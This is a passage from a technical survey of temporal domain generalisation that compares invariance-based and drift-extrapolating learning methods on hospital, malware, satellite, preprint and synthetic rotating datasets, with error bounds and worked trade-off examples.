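| Readmission | 61.3 ± 3.5 | 57.3 ± 4.5 | 56.5 ± 3.4 |
| Death in hospital | 72.9 ± 9.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 76.2 ± 6.3 |
| News | 70.4 ± 1.2 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 70.2 ± 1.1 |
| Preprints | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 42.3 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 0.9 |

ERM clearly outperforms the other two methods on the satellite images and the preprints. The three methods perform about the same on news, and results on Yearbook and readmission vary too much between runs to rank them.

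The main evidence for invariance comes from predicting deaths in hospital, where CORAL led ERM by 5.1 points on average. But ERM's runs vary so much that the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points. The lead also came entirely from the better of the two test periods. In the worse period, CORAL scored 64.8 and ERM 65.8. The averages imply that CORAL scored about 91 in the better period, which is higher than its 88.8 on the training years. Three runs are too few to tell whether CORAL's advantage is real.

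Guo and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on the same hospital's records, with 20 networks for each combination of task and method. They treated 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016 as source domains and tested on 2017–2019. The invariant methods were IRM, CORAL, adversarial alignment as in DANN, and MMD, which they used to match the distributions of predictions. They also tested GroupDRO, which minimises the error in the worst source domain without requiring invariance. They trained ERM on the same years, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

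None of the methods was consistently better than ERM. Some differences in each direction were statistically significant, but Guo and colleagues describe all of them as relatively small. In their abstract, they give the range of AUROC differences as −0.003 to 0.050 without stating which sign favours ERM. Training on newer data made more difference than learning invariance. Training ERM on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised AUROC by up to 4.9 points, and a model trained on the target period itself was up to 7.1 points better still. In the example of 100 patients, ERM trained on 2008–2016 and adversarial alignment would each miss 3 cases of sepsis, and they would raise 29 and 28 false alarms respectively.

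That version of adversarial alignment also trained on 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. An encoder that aligns the target's features should be less prone to the first failure, in which alignment holds on the sources but not on the target. The lack of any gain suggests that this failure was not the main obstacle, or that the penalty was too weak to align the features. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty weights on validation data from 2014–2016, they usually chose small ones that hardly affected training. Larger weights did not help either.

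Three source domains are also very few. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more source domains than environmental features, so three would be enough for at most two features. A hospital record contains far more quantities that could vary between periods. The study is good evidence that these methods do not prevent the fall in performance with the domains available in a hospital database, but weaker evidence about what they could do with many well-chosen domains.

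### Malware detection, where invariance helps

Training for invariance over time has done better on Android malware. *TIF* trains a model only on apps from 2014, treating each month as a domain, and tests it on apps from 2015 to June 2025 without updating it. The table gives the average monthly F1 for each year, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one type of neural network.

| Test year | Ordinary training | With temporal invariance | Gain |
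|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.069 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.794 | 0.068 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.028 |
| 2025 | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.038 |

Two other detectors, which use different descriptions of an app, gained about 0.06 in the first year. Ordinary regularisation explains little of this. The best of three standard techniques reached 0.869 in 2015.

From 2015 to 2025 the invariant network lost more than the ordinary one, 0.274 compared with 0.243. But it starts higher, and its score falls to a given level roughly one to two years later than the ordinary network's, which is a useful delay for a company that retrains every year. The 2025 results are based on little data, since that year's test set contains only 116 malicious apps.

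Invariance can help here partly because a malicious app's purpose can stay the same when its code changes. Airpush, a family of programs that force advertisements on the user, had to change its code when Android 8.0 restricted background activity, but it still had to fetch advertisements from the internet and display them repeatedly. Hiddad, a family absent from the training data, does much the same. *TIF* reports that the features that best separated malware from harmless apps in 2014 remained stable in later years, but that ordinary training often relied on others that did not. The source data therefore contained features that an invariant predictor could use.

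The paper's lists of important features only partly support this explanation. The invariant network gives more weight to general signals, such as a check for network access, while the ordinary network gives more weight to particular system functions. But the lists overlap. For Hiddad, the ordinary network ranks two general signals, for an active user and a newly installed app, second and third.

The method combines an invariance penalty with a contrastive loss, and only the penalty enforces invariance. The contrastive loss groups apps of the same class around several learned centres, so that very different malware families do not have to share one cluster. Training starts with this loss within each month, to build informative features, and adds the invariance penalty in a second stage. *TIF* gives each month its own scalar classifier and presents this as an improvement on IRM, but when every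 scalar equals 1, the penalty is IRM's practical penalty averaged over the months. The result is therefore directly relevant to IRM, although the paper does not compare the method with plain IRM or CORAL.

Its ablation lets readers separate the effects of the contrastive loss and the invariance penalty. The contrastive loss applies either in the first stage only or in both stages, and the last two columns show how much adding the invariance penalty changes the score in each case.

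| Test year | Gain from first-stage contrastive loss | Penalty added, contrastive loss in first stage only | Penalty added, contrastive loss in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.043 | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| 2017 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 2019 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 2021 | 0.015 | 0.027 | −0.003 |
| 2023 | −0.001 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

In the middle two columns, better features help most at first and stop helping by 2023. The penalty has no effect at first but helps more as the drift continues, as one would hope from an invariance that outlasts the training period. In the full method, however, the penalty's contribution peaks at 0.044 in 2018 and almost disappears from 2020 onwards. Invariance seems to help, but how much depends on the rest of the training.

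The gains were larger for malware families in the training data. On the earliest tenth of the test data, the score rose by 0.038 for known families and by 0.015 for new ones. On the last tenth, it rose by 0.042 for known families and by 0.024 for new ones. A known family can change its code but keep its behaviour, while a new family may have less in common with anything in the source domains.

Domain length also mattered. Monthly domains gave better results in 2015 (0.928, against 0.915 for quarterly domains), but quarterly domains gave better results in 2021 (0.750 against 0.717). Quarters differ more from one another than months do, and each contains more apps. The 2021 result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that stable features are easier to identify when the unstable relation varies more between sources.

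T-stability, which *TIF* uses for comparison, shows more clearly that making a detector more stable over time can lower its initial score. The method restricts features whose contribution to a linear detector changes over time. It lowered the score from 0.858 to 0.824 in 2015 but raised it from 0.645 to 0.716 in 2021 and from 0.595 to 0.636 in 2025. The loss between 2015 and 2025 shrank from 0.263 to 0.188. T-stability reduced a detector's decline more than any other method in this comparison.

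These results concern malware that changes without regard to the detector. *TIF* excludes attackers who know how the detector works and adapt to it. Such an attacker could also look for ways to avoid the stable features, so their stability in a period when nobody tried this is weak evidence of how long they would last.

### Whether invariance makes the fall larger

ERM uses no invariance penalty, yet its accuracy falls on all six tasks in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, so fixed invariance cannot be the general cause of the fall. It could still make the fall larger. Scores on the later years alone cannot show whether it does, because a method may already be worse on the training years. The table gives each method's fall in points.

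| Task | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 18.5 | 20.7 | 16.6 |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Readmission | 11.7 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Death in hospital | 18.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| News | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Preprints | 7.8 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Average | 11.5 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The averages are almost the same. On the satellite images, IRM has the lowest accuracy on later years but also the smallest drop, because it was already 11.5 points behind ERM on the training years, before any drift.

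The preprints are the best evidence of harm. CORAL scores 53.3% on the training years against ERM's 53.8%, but it falls 3.1 points more than ERM on later years, well beyond the variation between runs. IRM ends up 10.2 points behind ERM, but it was already 7.5 points behind on the training years. The extra falls on Yearbook and readmission are within the variation between runs.

Even this comparison is uncertain because *Wild-Time* gives conflicting descriptions of the training. The main text describes training the invariant methods one time step at a time, but ERM on all years together. The appendix instead describes sampling from the whole training period. If the main text is right, the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of the training order.

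The benchmark's results for plain fine-tuning, which trains on the years in order without any penalty, show how much the order can matter. On the satellite images, fine-tuning scored 44.2%, close to IRM's 45.0% and far below ERM's 54.1%, so incremental training could explain IRM's poor result there. On the preprints, fine-tuning scored 50.3%, better than ERM, and its score fell by only 1.1 points. Incremental training should then have helped CORAL and IRM, and their penalties would have done more harm than the comparison with ERM suggests.

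The sliding windows can also reduce the share of recent data in training. Seven four-year windows cover the ten training years of the preprint task, and only one includes 2016. If training draws equally from all seven, about 4% of the examples come from 2016, compared with 12% under ERM. This is a disadvantage when recent data are the most useful. But it is probably not the main reason for the poor results, because the original versions of the methods, without sliding windows, scored slightly lower (40.8% for CORAL and 35.1% for IRM).

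A newer experiment on satellite images avoids some of these problems. Jiang and colleagues (2026) used years as the source domains and gave every method the same pretrained network and five training runs.

| Method | Later accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 9.1 |
| IRM | 46.7% | 8.9 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7% | 8.7 |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 8.9 |

IRM neither helped nor hurt, so its nine-point deficit in the earlier benchmark probably came from the set-up rather than from invariance itself. LADDER, which lets the prediction rule vary between domains, was 3.5 points more accurate, but its accuracy fell at least as much as IRM's. It kept most of its advantage when all the source classifiers had equal weight, and giving more weight to sources that resembled the target added only half a point. Unlike ERM and IRM, LADDER also uses unlabelled images from the target to set its weights.

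None of these studies measures how far the targets lie from the source mixture, so they cannot show that this distance makes invariance fail. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not separate covariate drift from concept drift. The preprints contain some of both, since new topics appear and old phrases change their meaning. For example, a title about attacks on neural networks used to suggest the security category, but such titles later became more common in machine learning. Aligning features across the training years cannot anticipate such a change, but this does not explain why the change should hurt CORAL's performance more than ERM's. Changing class shares, which Yao and colleagues found in all their datasets, can make alignment harmful, but that harm should already be visible on the training years, where CORAL lost only half a point. Refitting the final classifier on labelled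 preprints from after 2016, as Galstyan and colleagues did for other data, would show whether alignment had removed useful information or only left the classifier out of date.

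## Methods that let the invariance change with the drift

Methods that learn a fixed invariance do not use the order of the domains. If the drift follows a pattern, that order shows how each domain changed into the next, and a model may be able to extrapolate the pattern to targets far from every source mixture. Pham and colleagues base both an error bound and a method, AIRL, on this idea. Newer methods extrapolate the drift in other ways, but all of them depend on the pattern continuing.

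### A bound for ordered domains

Pham and colleagues assume that applying a mapping $m_t$ to an example drawn from domain $t$ produces an example from domain $t+1$. On Circle, every mapping is the same 6° rotation, while on Circle-Hard the mapping changes from one domain to the next. A mechanism is a rule that generates the sequence of mappings. The developer does not know the true mechanism and has to pick a candidate $M$ from some class $\mathcal M$.

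Applying the candidate's mapping to the real domain $t-1$ gives a forecast of domain $t$, and the model for period $t$ is the one with the lowest training loss on that forecast. Suppose there are $T$ sources, $K$ targets and $n$ examples per domain, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on the targets is at most

$$\hat E_{\text{src}}+5\sqrt2\,D_{\text{src}}(M)+\Phi_{\text{err}}+2\sqrt2\,\Phi_{\text{dist}}+\frac{6B}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log((T+K)/\delta)}{2n}},$$

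where

$$\Phi_{\text{err}}=\sup_{M'\in\mathcal M}\big(E_{\text{tgt}}(M')-E_{\text{src}}(M')\big),\qquad \Phi_{\text{dist}}=\sup_{M'\in\mathcal M}\big(D_{\text{tgt}}(M')-D_{\text{src}}(M')\big).$$

| Term | Meaning | Can source data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat E_{\text{src}}$ | Training error of the models on the forecasts of the source domains | Yes |
| $D_{\text{src}}(M)$ | Distance between forecast and real source domains (square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over domains) | Yes |
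| $\Phi_{\text{err}}$ | The most by which any candidate's best models err more on the targets than on the sources | No |
| $\Phi_{\text{dist}}$ | The most by which any candidate's forecasts are further off on the targets than on the sources | No |
| Last two terms | Sampling error, which shrinks as $n$ grows; $B$ limits the flexibility of the models | Yes |

The printed theorem swaps the coefficients of $\Phi_{\text{err}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{dist}}$, but the paper's definitions and proof lead to the version above. The proof uses a lemma that moving a model from one domain to another raises its expected loss by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the divergence between them. It applies the lemma twice on the targets, each time replacing the target distance with $D_{\text{src}}+\Phi_{\text{dist}}$, which gives $\Phi_{\text{dist}}$ the coefficient $2\sqrt2$. Three more applications on the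 sources bring the coefficient of $D_{\text{src}}$ to $5\sqrt2$. The gap between target and source error enters once, so $\Phi_{\text{err}}$ has the coefficient 1.

These constants make the bound loose. Since $5\sqrt2$ is about 7.1, the second term alone exceeds 1 once the average distance passes 0.14. For Gaussians with unit variance, forecasts that are typically off by 0.4 standard deviations are enough to pass that threshold.

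Beyond the first target, the bound also assumes that the developer receives each target domain before having to predict the next. The developer can forecast the first target by mapping the newest source, but under the theorem's definitions, forecasting the second requires mapping the first target, which the developer does not have.

### From nearness to regularity

$\Phi_{\text{err}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{dist}}$ compare the past with an unsampled future, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no effective way to estimate these terms from finite data. A narrower class of mechanisms shrinks both terms but may exclude the true mechanism.

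In the drifting-slope example, where $y=tz+\text{noise}$ and the sources have slopes 1 to 4, both terms can be zero or large for the same source data, depending on how the slope changes next. Each candidate mechanism adds a constant $c$ to the slope every period. If the slope keeps rising by 1, a candidate with the wrong $c$ is off by the same amount in the future as in the past, so both terms are zero (ignoring the first period, which has no earlier period to forecast it from). If the slope instead falls from 4 to 3, the candidate $c=1$, which was perfect on every source, forecasts a slope of 5, and both terms are large.

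This bound assumes that the drift continues in a pattern that can be learned from the sources, whereas the convex-hull bound assumed that the target was near some mixture of the sources. The new assumption allows targets at any distance from those mixtures, but it is no easier to check before the targets arrive.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators*, put a number on such regularity. Take the single mapping whose worst forecast, over all domains past and future, is as good as possible. An environment is $\lambda$-consistent if this mapping's forecast errors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, differ by at most $\lambda$ between any two domains. Their bound for the next domain then simplifies to

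$$R_{\text{next}}(h)\le R_{\text{forecast}}(h)+G\Big(\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}+\sqrt{\lambda/2}\Big),$$

where $G$ is the range of the loss and $\bar\kappa$ is the average divergence, within each class, between forecast and real source domains.

Earlier theories of gradual drift required neighbouring domains to be similar, but consistency does not. On Circle, a single rotation forecasts every domain exactly, so $\lambda$ would be zero even if each step were 60° instead of 6°. Zeng and colleagues stress that $\lambda$ is a property of any environment, not an assumption. But its definition includes the target, and the bound is informative only if $\lambda$ is small, so a developer who relies on the bound is still making an assumption about the future.

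### Invariance between neighbours

Learning to map pictures to pictures is difficult, so Pham and colleagues work with features. They first reweight the data to remove changes in class shares. If girls make up 50% of the portraits in one decade and 60% in the next, each girl's portrait from the earlier decade gets a weight of 1.2 and each boy's a weight of 0.8. After this reweighting, the divergence between the forecast and the real domain equals the average divergence within the classes, so aligning each class separately is enough.

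For each pair of neighbouring domains there are two encoders, $f_t$ for the older domain and $g_t$ for the newer one. Pairwise invariance requires

$$P_t(f_t(X)\mid Y=y)=P_{t+1}(g_t(X)\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

Domain $t$ thus passes through $g_{t-1}$ when it is the newer member of a pair and through $f_t$ when it is the older one. If these two encoders were the same, the invariance would be fixed, as in the ablation on Circle-Hard. Because they can differ, aligning neighbours does not align all the sources. On Circle, suppose $f_t$ rotates its input by 6° and $g_t$ leaves its input unchanged. Every neighbouring pair then matches exactly, but the unrotated features of the first and last of the 30 domains remain 174° apart. The older data still help, because rotating them produces extra training examples for the next domain.

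Pairwise invariance can also hold under some forms of concept drift. For example, if the fashion for long hair reverses between two decades, an $f_t$ that swaps "long" and "short" aligns the two decades within each class. A single encoder for both decades could do that only by discarding hair length.

### How AIRL works

AIRL consists of three networks. An encoder turns each input into 32 features. A transformer layer uses learned weights to combine the features of domain $t$ with those of earlier domains. The encoder and transformer together act as $f_t$, and the encoder alone acts as $g_t$. The examples do not have to correspond across domains, so the same person need not appear in two decades.

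The third network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a memory), takes the weights of all earlier classifiers and outputs the weights of the next one. For ten digits, each domain's classifier has 1,386 weights. Training minimises the classification loss on both members of each pair plus a CORAL-style penalty on the difference between their feature covariances within each class. To predict for a later target, the LSTM runs forward as many steps as needed.

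The method simplifies its theory in two ways. The penalty compares only covariances, whereas the bound concerns whole distributions. Pham and colleagues also leave out the transformer at test time, because it needs data from earlier domains that may not be available in use. The encoder is the same network in every period, so only the classifier changes from one target to the next.

The table gives average accuracy on the next five domains, with every method retrained as each new domain arrives. DRAIN generates future network weights, TKNets is the method of Zeng and colleagues, and DDA transforms old data to simulate future data.

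| Method | Circle | Circle-Hard | 30 rotations | Yearbook | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.6% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 90.8% | 69.0% |
| DRAIN | 86.8% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 89.6% | 64.7% |
| TKNets | 91.8% | 64.2% | 74.4% | 92.1% | 64.1% |
| DDA | 72.1% | 65.3% | 78.2% | 86.7% | 70.1% |
| AIRL | 92.3% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 93.1% | 73.0% |

AIRL beats ERM on all five datasets, by 20.9 percentage points on the rotated digits and by 2.3 on the school portraits. In the paper's own results, DDA is slightly ahead of AIRL on the rotated digits, though by less than the variation between runs, which contradicts the paper's claim that AIRL outperforms every other method on every dataset and measure.

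The other three methods also follow the drift, but they beat ERM in only seven of fifteen comparisons, partly because they were designed to predict one domain ahead and Pham and colleagues used the same predicted model for all five targets. TKNets does well where the domains drift in equal steps but falls below ERM on Circle-Hard, where the steps grow. A method that assumes the wrong pattern of drift can therefore do worse than one that ignores time.

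### Extrapolating model weights

DRAIN treats the weights of successive models as a sequence and trains a recurrent network to continue it. This takes a lot of compute for large models, because the recurrent network has to read and produce every weight that changes.

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, avoid generating weights at all. Their method, TEA, trains a base model on all sources and then fine-tunes it on one domain after another, from the newest to the oldest, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far. This gives one "expert" per period. TEA summarises the differences between the experts by a few principal components and uses a standard time-series model to forecast where the next domain will lie along them. The final model is a weighted average of the experts, with weights

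$$\alpha_i=\frac{(d_{\max}-d_i)^r}{\sum_j(d_{\max}-d_j)^r},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from expert $i$ to the forecast, $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance, and $r$ controls how strongly the average favours the nearest experts.

TEA's forecast can fall outside the range of the source experts, but its model is a weighted average of those experts and must stay within it. With source slopes of 1 to 4, a forecast of 5 and $r=5$, the average slope is 3.88, so extrapolating the forecast only gives recent experts more weight. TEA still averaged 75.8% on future domains across seven datasets, compared with 72.7% for ERM, 69.2% for IRM and 68.1% for CORAL. DiWA, which averages models without regard to time, reached 74.1% (the mean of its seven scores, although the paper's summary row lists 74.8%), so ordinary averaging may account for nearly half of TEA's gain over ERM. The direction of time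 also matters, since TEA's average fell to 70.1%, below ERM's, when Liu and colleagues reversed the weights so that the most distant experts counted most.

### Extrapolating dynamics

TKNets builds on Koopman theory. Even if a system changes in a complicated way, some measurements of it may change linearly, so that one fixed matrix takes them from each period to the next. For example, when a point moves around a circle at constant speed, its angle jumps from 360° back to 0°, but its two coordinates follow a fixed rotation matrix.

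TKNets learns both the measurements and the matrix. For each class, it averages the features of the newest source domain and uses the matrix to move that average forward one period. It then assigns each new example to the class whose moved average is nearest, so it has to keep source data at test time.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, apply the same theory to model weights. An encoder compresses the weights at time $t$ into a short vector $z(t)$, which they describe as a sum of modes:

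$$z(t)=\mathrm{Re}\sum_k a_k\,e^{(\sigma_k+i\omega_k)t}.$$

Each mode oscillates with frequency $\omega_k$ and grows or decays at rate $\sigma_k$. The formula works for any date, so the domains need not be evenly spaced. The method extends slow, lasting modes into the future and freezes the others at their last observed value, on the assumption that short-lived fluctuations are mostly noise.

Their theory also shows how errors accumulate. If no mode grows, the error in the extended part of $z$ is at most

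$$\varepsilon_b+B\,(t-t_T)\,\varepsilon_\lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon_b$ is the error in the modes' sizes at the last source date $t_T$, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is the error in their rates and frequencies, and $B$ limits the size of the true modes. Estimating a rotation of 18° per period as 19° gives an error of 1° after one period and 20° after twenty. If the fitted modes grow, the bound rises exponentially, which is why the training loss penalises growth.

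Such forecasts can produce much larger errors than ignoring time does. In the 2-Moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points rotate over time. On a version with irregularly spaced dates, ignoring time gave an error of 13.5%. *FreKoo++* reports 1.3% for its own method, but 39.6% for TKNets and 53.2% for DRAIN, which is no better than guessing. On the evenly spaced version, which tests only the next domain, DRAIN's error was 3.2%, against 22.4% for ignoring time. The two versions differ in both spacing and how far ahead they test, so it is unclear which difference caused DRAIN to fail.

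### Extrapolating latent causes

A model that follows the drift can track the wrong feature. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* gives the example of a traffic camera whose pictures of vehicles were mostly taken during the day. A model trained to track changes in these pictures may learn to follow the light and report a car whenever it is daytime.

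The paper's method, SYNC, divides the factors that generate a picture into stable and changing ones, and each group into causes of the label and irrelevant factors. A further "drift factor" represents changes in how the causes determine the label. Like MISTS, the method of Xie and colleagues, SYNC penalises information that the stable and changing features share. To find the causal features, it favours stable features that agree across neighbouring domains within a class, and changing features that agree with those stable ones.

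According to a theorem, the resulting predictor is optimal in each period, but the definition of "optimal" assumes that the period's drift factor is known. For a future domain, SYNC has to forecast that factor, and the theorem does not cover the accuracy of the forecast.

SYNC averaged 73.1% on future domains across seven datasets, compared with 63.9% for ERM. About three quarters of the gain came from the synthetic Circle and Sine datasets. The average gain was 2.3 points on the four datasets that drift naturally (portraits, traffic pictures, electricity records and online news), and SYNC was 0.3 points worse than ERM on the news data.

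SDE-EDG, the best earlier drift-following method on average, reached 71.9% overall but only 55.4% on the worst future domains, slightly less than the 56.1% of iDAG, a causal method for unordered domains. The paper suggests that invariant features limit how far performance falls when a forecast fails. SYNC's ablation on rotated digits is consistent with this, since the loss term for stable causes gave the larger improvement on the worst target, while the term for changing causes gave the larger improvement on average. SYNC reached 63.4% on the worst domains.

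### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments train small networks from scratch. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, test whether drift still matters for pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. They start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Their method, LoTiC, puts a small square matrix between the two and lets only that matrix change with time:

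$$W+B\,F_t\,A,\qquad F_t=e^{tG}.$$

$B$, $A$ and $G$ are trained on all sources together. In the reported setting, $F_t$ has 64 entries per weight matrix. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the time-dependent part adds 0.13% to the trainable parameter count. DRAIN needed 514 times as many trainable parameters as plain LoRA, even on a 66-million-parameter model.

The table gives error rates on future domains. "Pooled" means ERM with LoRA.

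| Task | Model | Pooled | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating 2-Moons | LLaMA-3, 8B | 21.8% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Rotated digits | DINOv2, 86M | 20.0% | 18.7% | 8.6% |
| School portraits | DINOv2, 0.3B | 12.5% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| News headlines | LLaMA-3, 8B | 19.3% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Preprint titles | LLaMA-3, 8B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 42.6% |

On 2-Moons, training on the newest source alone gave an error of 12.7%, much lower than pooling all fifteen sources. The sources rotate through 252°, so the same point belongs to different crescents in different domains, and pooling trains the model on contradictory labels. On the rotated digits, pooling did better, with an error of 20.0% compared with 45.9% for the newest source alone. Each domain contains only 200 images, and a rotated 4 is usually still recognisable as a 4, so older images add information without introducing conflicting labels.

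The rotations also suit LoTiC unusually well, because the matrix exponential $e^{tG}$ can represent a steady rotation exactly. Cai and colleagues compared it with other ways of changing $F_t$ on the school portraits, using the smaller DINOv2 model. Ordinary LoRA, which does not change over time, had an error of 13.8%. Changing $F_t$ with a recurrent network reduced the error to 12.9%, a learned function of time reduced it to 11.5%, and the matrix exponential reduced it to 9.3%.

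For text, using a larger model reduces error far more than following the drift does. On preprint titles, moving from a 66-million-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 lowered the pooled error from 54.1% to 43.5%, and LoTiC then lowered it by another 0.9 points. On headlines, the larger model lowered the error by 9.9 points and LoTiC by a further 0.3. LLaMA-3's pretraining data probably include text from the test years, which would leave less drift to forecast.

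### When the drift turns back

Suppose the slope in the earlier example rises from 1 to 4 over the sources, then falls to 3 at $t=5$. The table compares the excess squared errors in this case with those when the slope continues to 5. The TEA-style average is the one computed above.

| Predictor | Slope used | Error if the slope is 5 | Error if the slope is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 5 | 0 | 4 |
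| Newest source | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| TEA-style average | 3.88 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| Pooled training | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

After a reversal, extrapolation is the worst of the four methods, even though it fitted the past perfectly, and pooled training, which ignores time, is the best. Testing the methods on the newest source would not have helped, because extrapolating from the first three slopes predicts the fourth exactly, so extrapolation would have scored best.

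If these are the only two possibilities, linear extrapolation has a lower expected error than the newest source only when the drift has more than a 75% chance of continuing. Pooled training beats the newest source only when that chance is below 12.5%. At even odds, the newest source's slope of 4 is the best choice. Full extrapolation therefore makes sense only with considerable confidence that the trend will continue, even when it has held without exception so far.

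Some reversals are predictable. Electricity demand rises and falls every day, and a method with oscillating modes, like that of Yu and colleagues, can learn to expect the turn after observing several cycles. It cannot learn this from four points on a single upward stretch, because they contain no sign of a turn.

Liu and colleagues tried to imitate abrupt change by shuffling the source domains before applying TEA. On school portraits, accuracy fell only from 95.95% to 95.47%, while ERM scored 88.46%. On satellite images, it fell from 62.45% to 60.85%, while ERM scored 59.76%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means most of TEA's advantage on the portraits did not depend on the true order of the domains. Shuffling the sources removes a pattern from the training data, which is a milder problem than a pattern that holds throughout training and then breaks.

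### Few time points and long horizons

Even a trend that continues is hard to extrapolate from a handful of noisy domains. Let the slope rise by $d$ per period, and let the developer estimate each of the four source slopes with standard error $s$. The expected excess errors one period ahead are

$$\underbrace{1.5\,s^2}_{\text{linear extrapolation}},\qquad \underbrace{d^2+s^2}_{\text{newest source}},\qquad \underbrace{6.25\,d^2+0.25\,s^2}_{\text{pooled training}}.$$

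Extrapolation is best when $d$ is more than about 0.71 times $s$. Using only the newest source is best between 0.38 and 0.71 times $s$, and pooled training is best below that. Real drift can therefore be too slow to be worth modelling. This may partly explain why the methods gain so much on rotations and so little on headlines, which have only four source years.

Extrapolation error also grows with distance. With four sources it is $1.5s^2$ one period ahead, $6.3s^2$ four periods ahead and $61.5s^2$ sixteen periods ahead. Sixteen sources would reduce the first two figures to about $0.28s^2$ and $0.45s^2$, provided the trend was linear for all sixteen periods.

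Pham and colleagues trained each method once, on the first half of the sequence. On Circle, Circle-Hard and the rotated digits, every method's average accuracy fell as more distant targets were included. Cai and colleagues show in detail one such failure on 2-Moons that a test on the next domain alone would have missed. Koodos, which models the path of the weights continuously, fitted the sources as well as LoTiC did and was still accurate on the first target, but its decision boundary then stopped turning while the data went on rotating.

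TEA's results on school portraits also depend on the set-up. In its own paper, which used sixteen source periods and five target periods, TEA beat ERM by 7.5 points. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, where the source data end in 1969 and the target data run to 2013, it was 0.6 to 1.3 points worse than ERM. The longer horizon is only one possible explanation, because Cai and colleagues also used different, pretrained models.

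### Retraining as the practical alternative

A developer who regularly receives new labels may not need a forecast. In the slope example, a model retrained every period on the newest data has an excess error of 1 whether the slope rises or falls by one. The error depends on how quickly labels arrive. If the newest labelled data are three periods old and the slope keeps rising, the error is 9, and extrapolation becomes more attractive.

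In the main test by Pham and colleagues, AIRL outperforms ERM even though both are retrained whenever a domain arrives, so retraining does not make drift-following methods redundant there. But their ERM gives old and new data equal weight, and training on all the data, then fine-tuning on the newest domain, works better. Liu and colleagues include such a model in their ablation, as the last of TEA's experts. It averaged 74.1% over the seven datasets, compared with 72.7% for ERM and 75.8% for the full method, so a little under half of the gain over ERM required no forecast. On preprint titles with the largest model, Cai and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the sources in order, without modeling the drift, gave an error of 41.8%, compared with 42.6% for LoTiC.

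Where labels are slow or expensive, a model can instead adapt at test time to unlabelled inputs from the target. This should work for rotated digits, because the angle is visible in the images, but it cannot work in the slope example, where only labels show which way the slope has moved. A few labels from each new period would show both that direction and whether a forecast already in use has started to go wrong.
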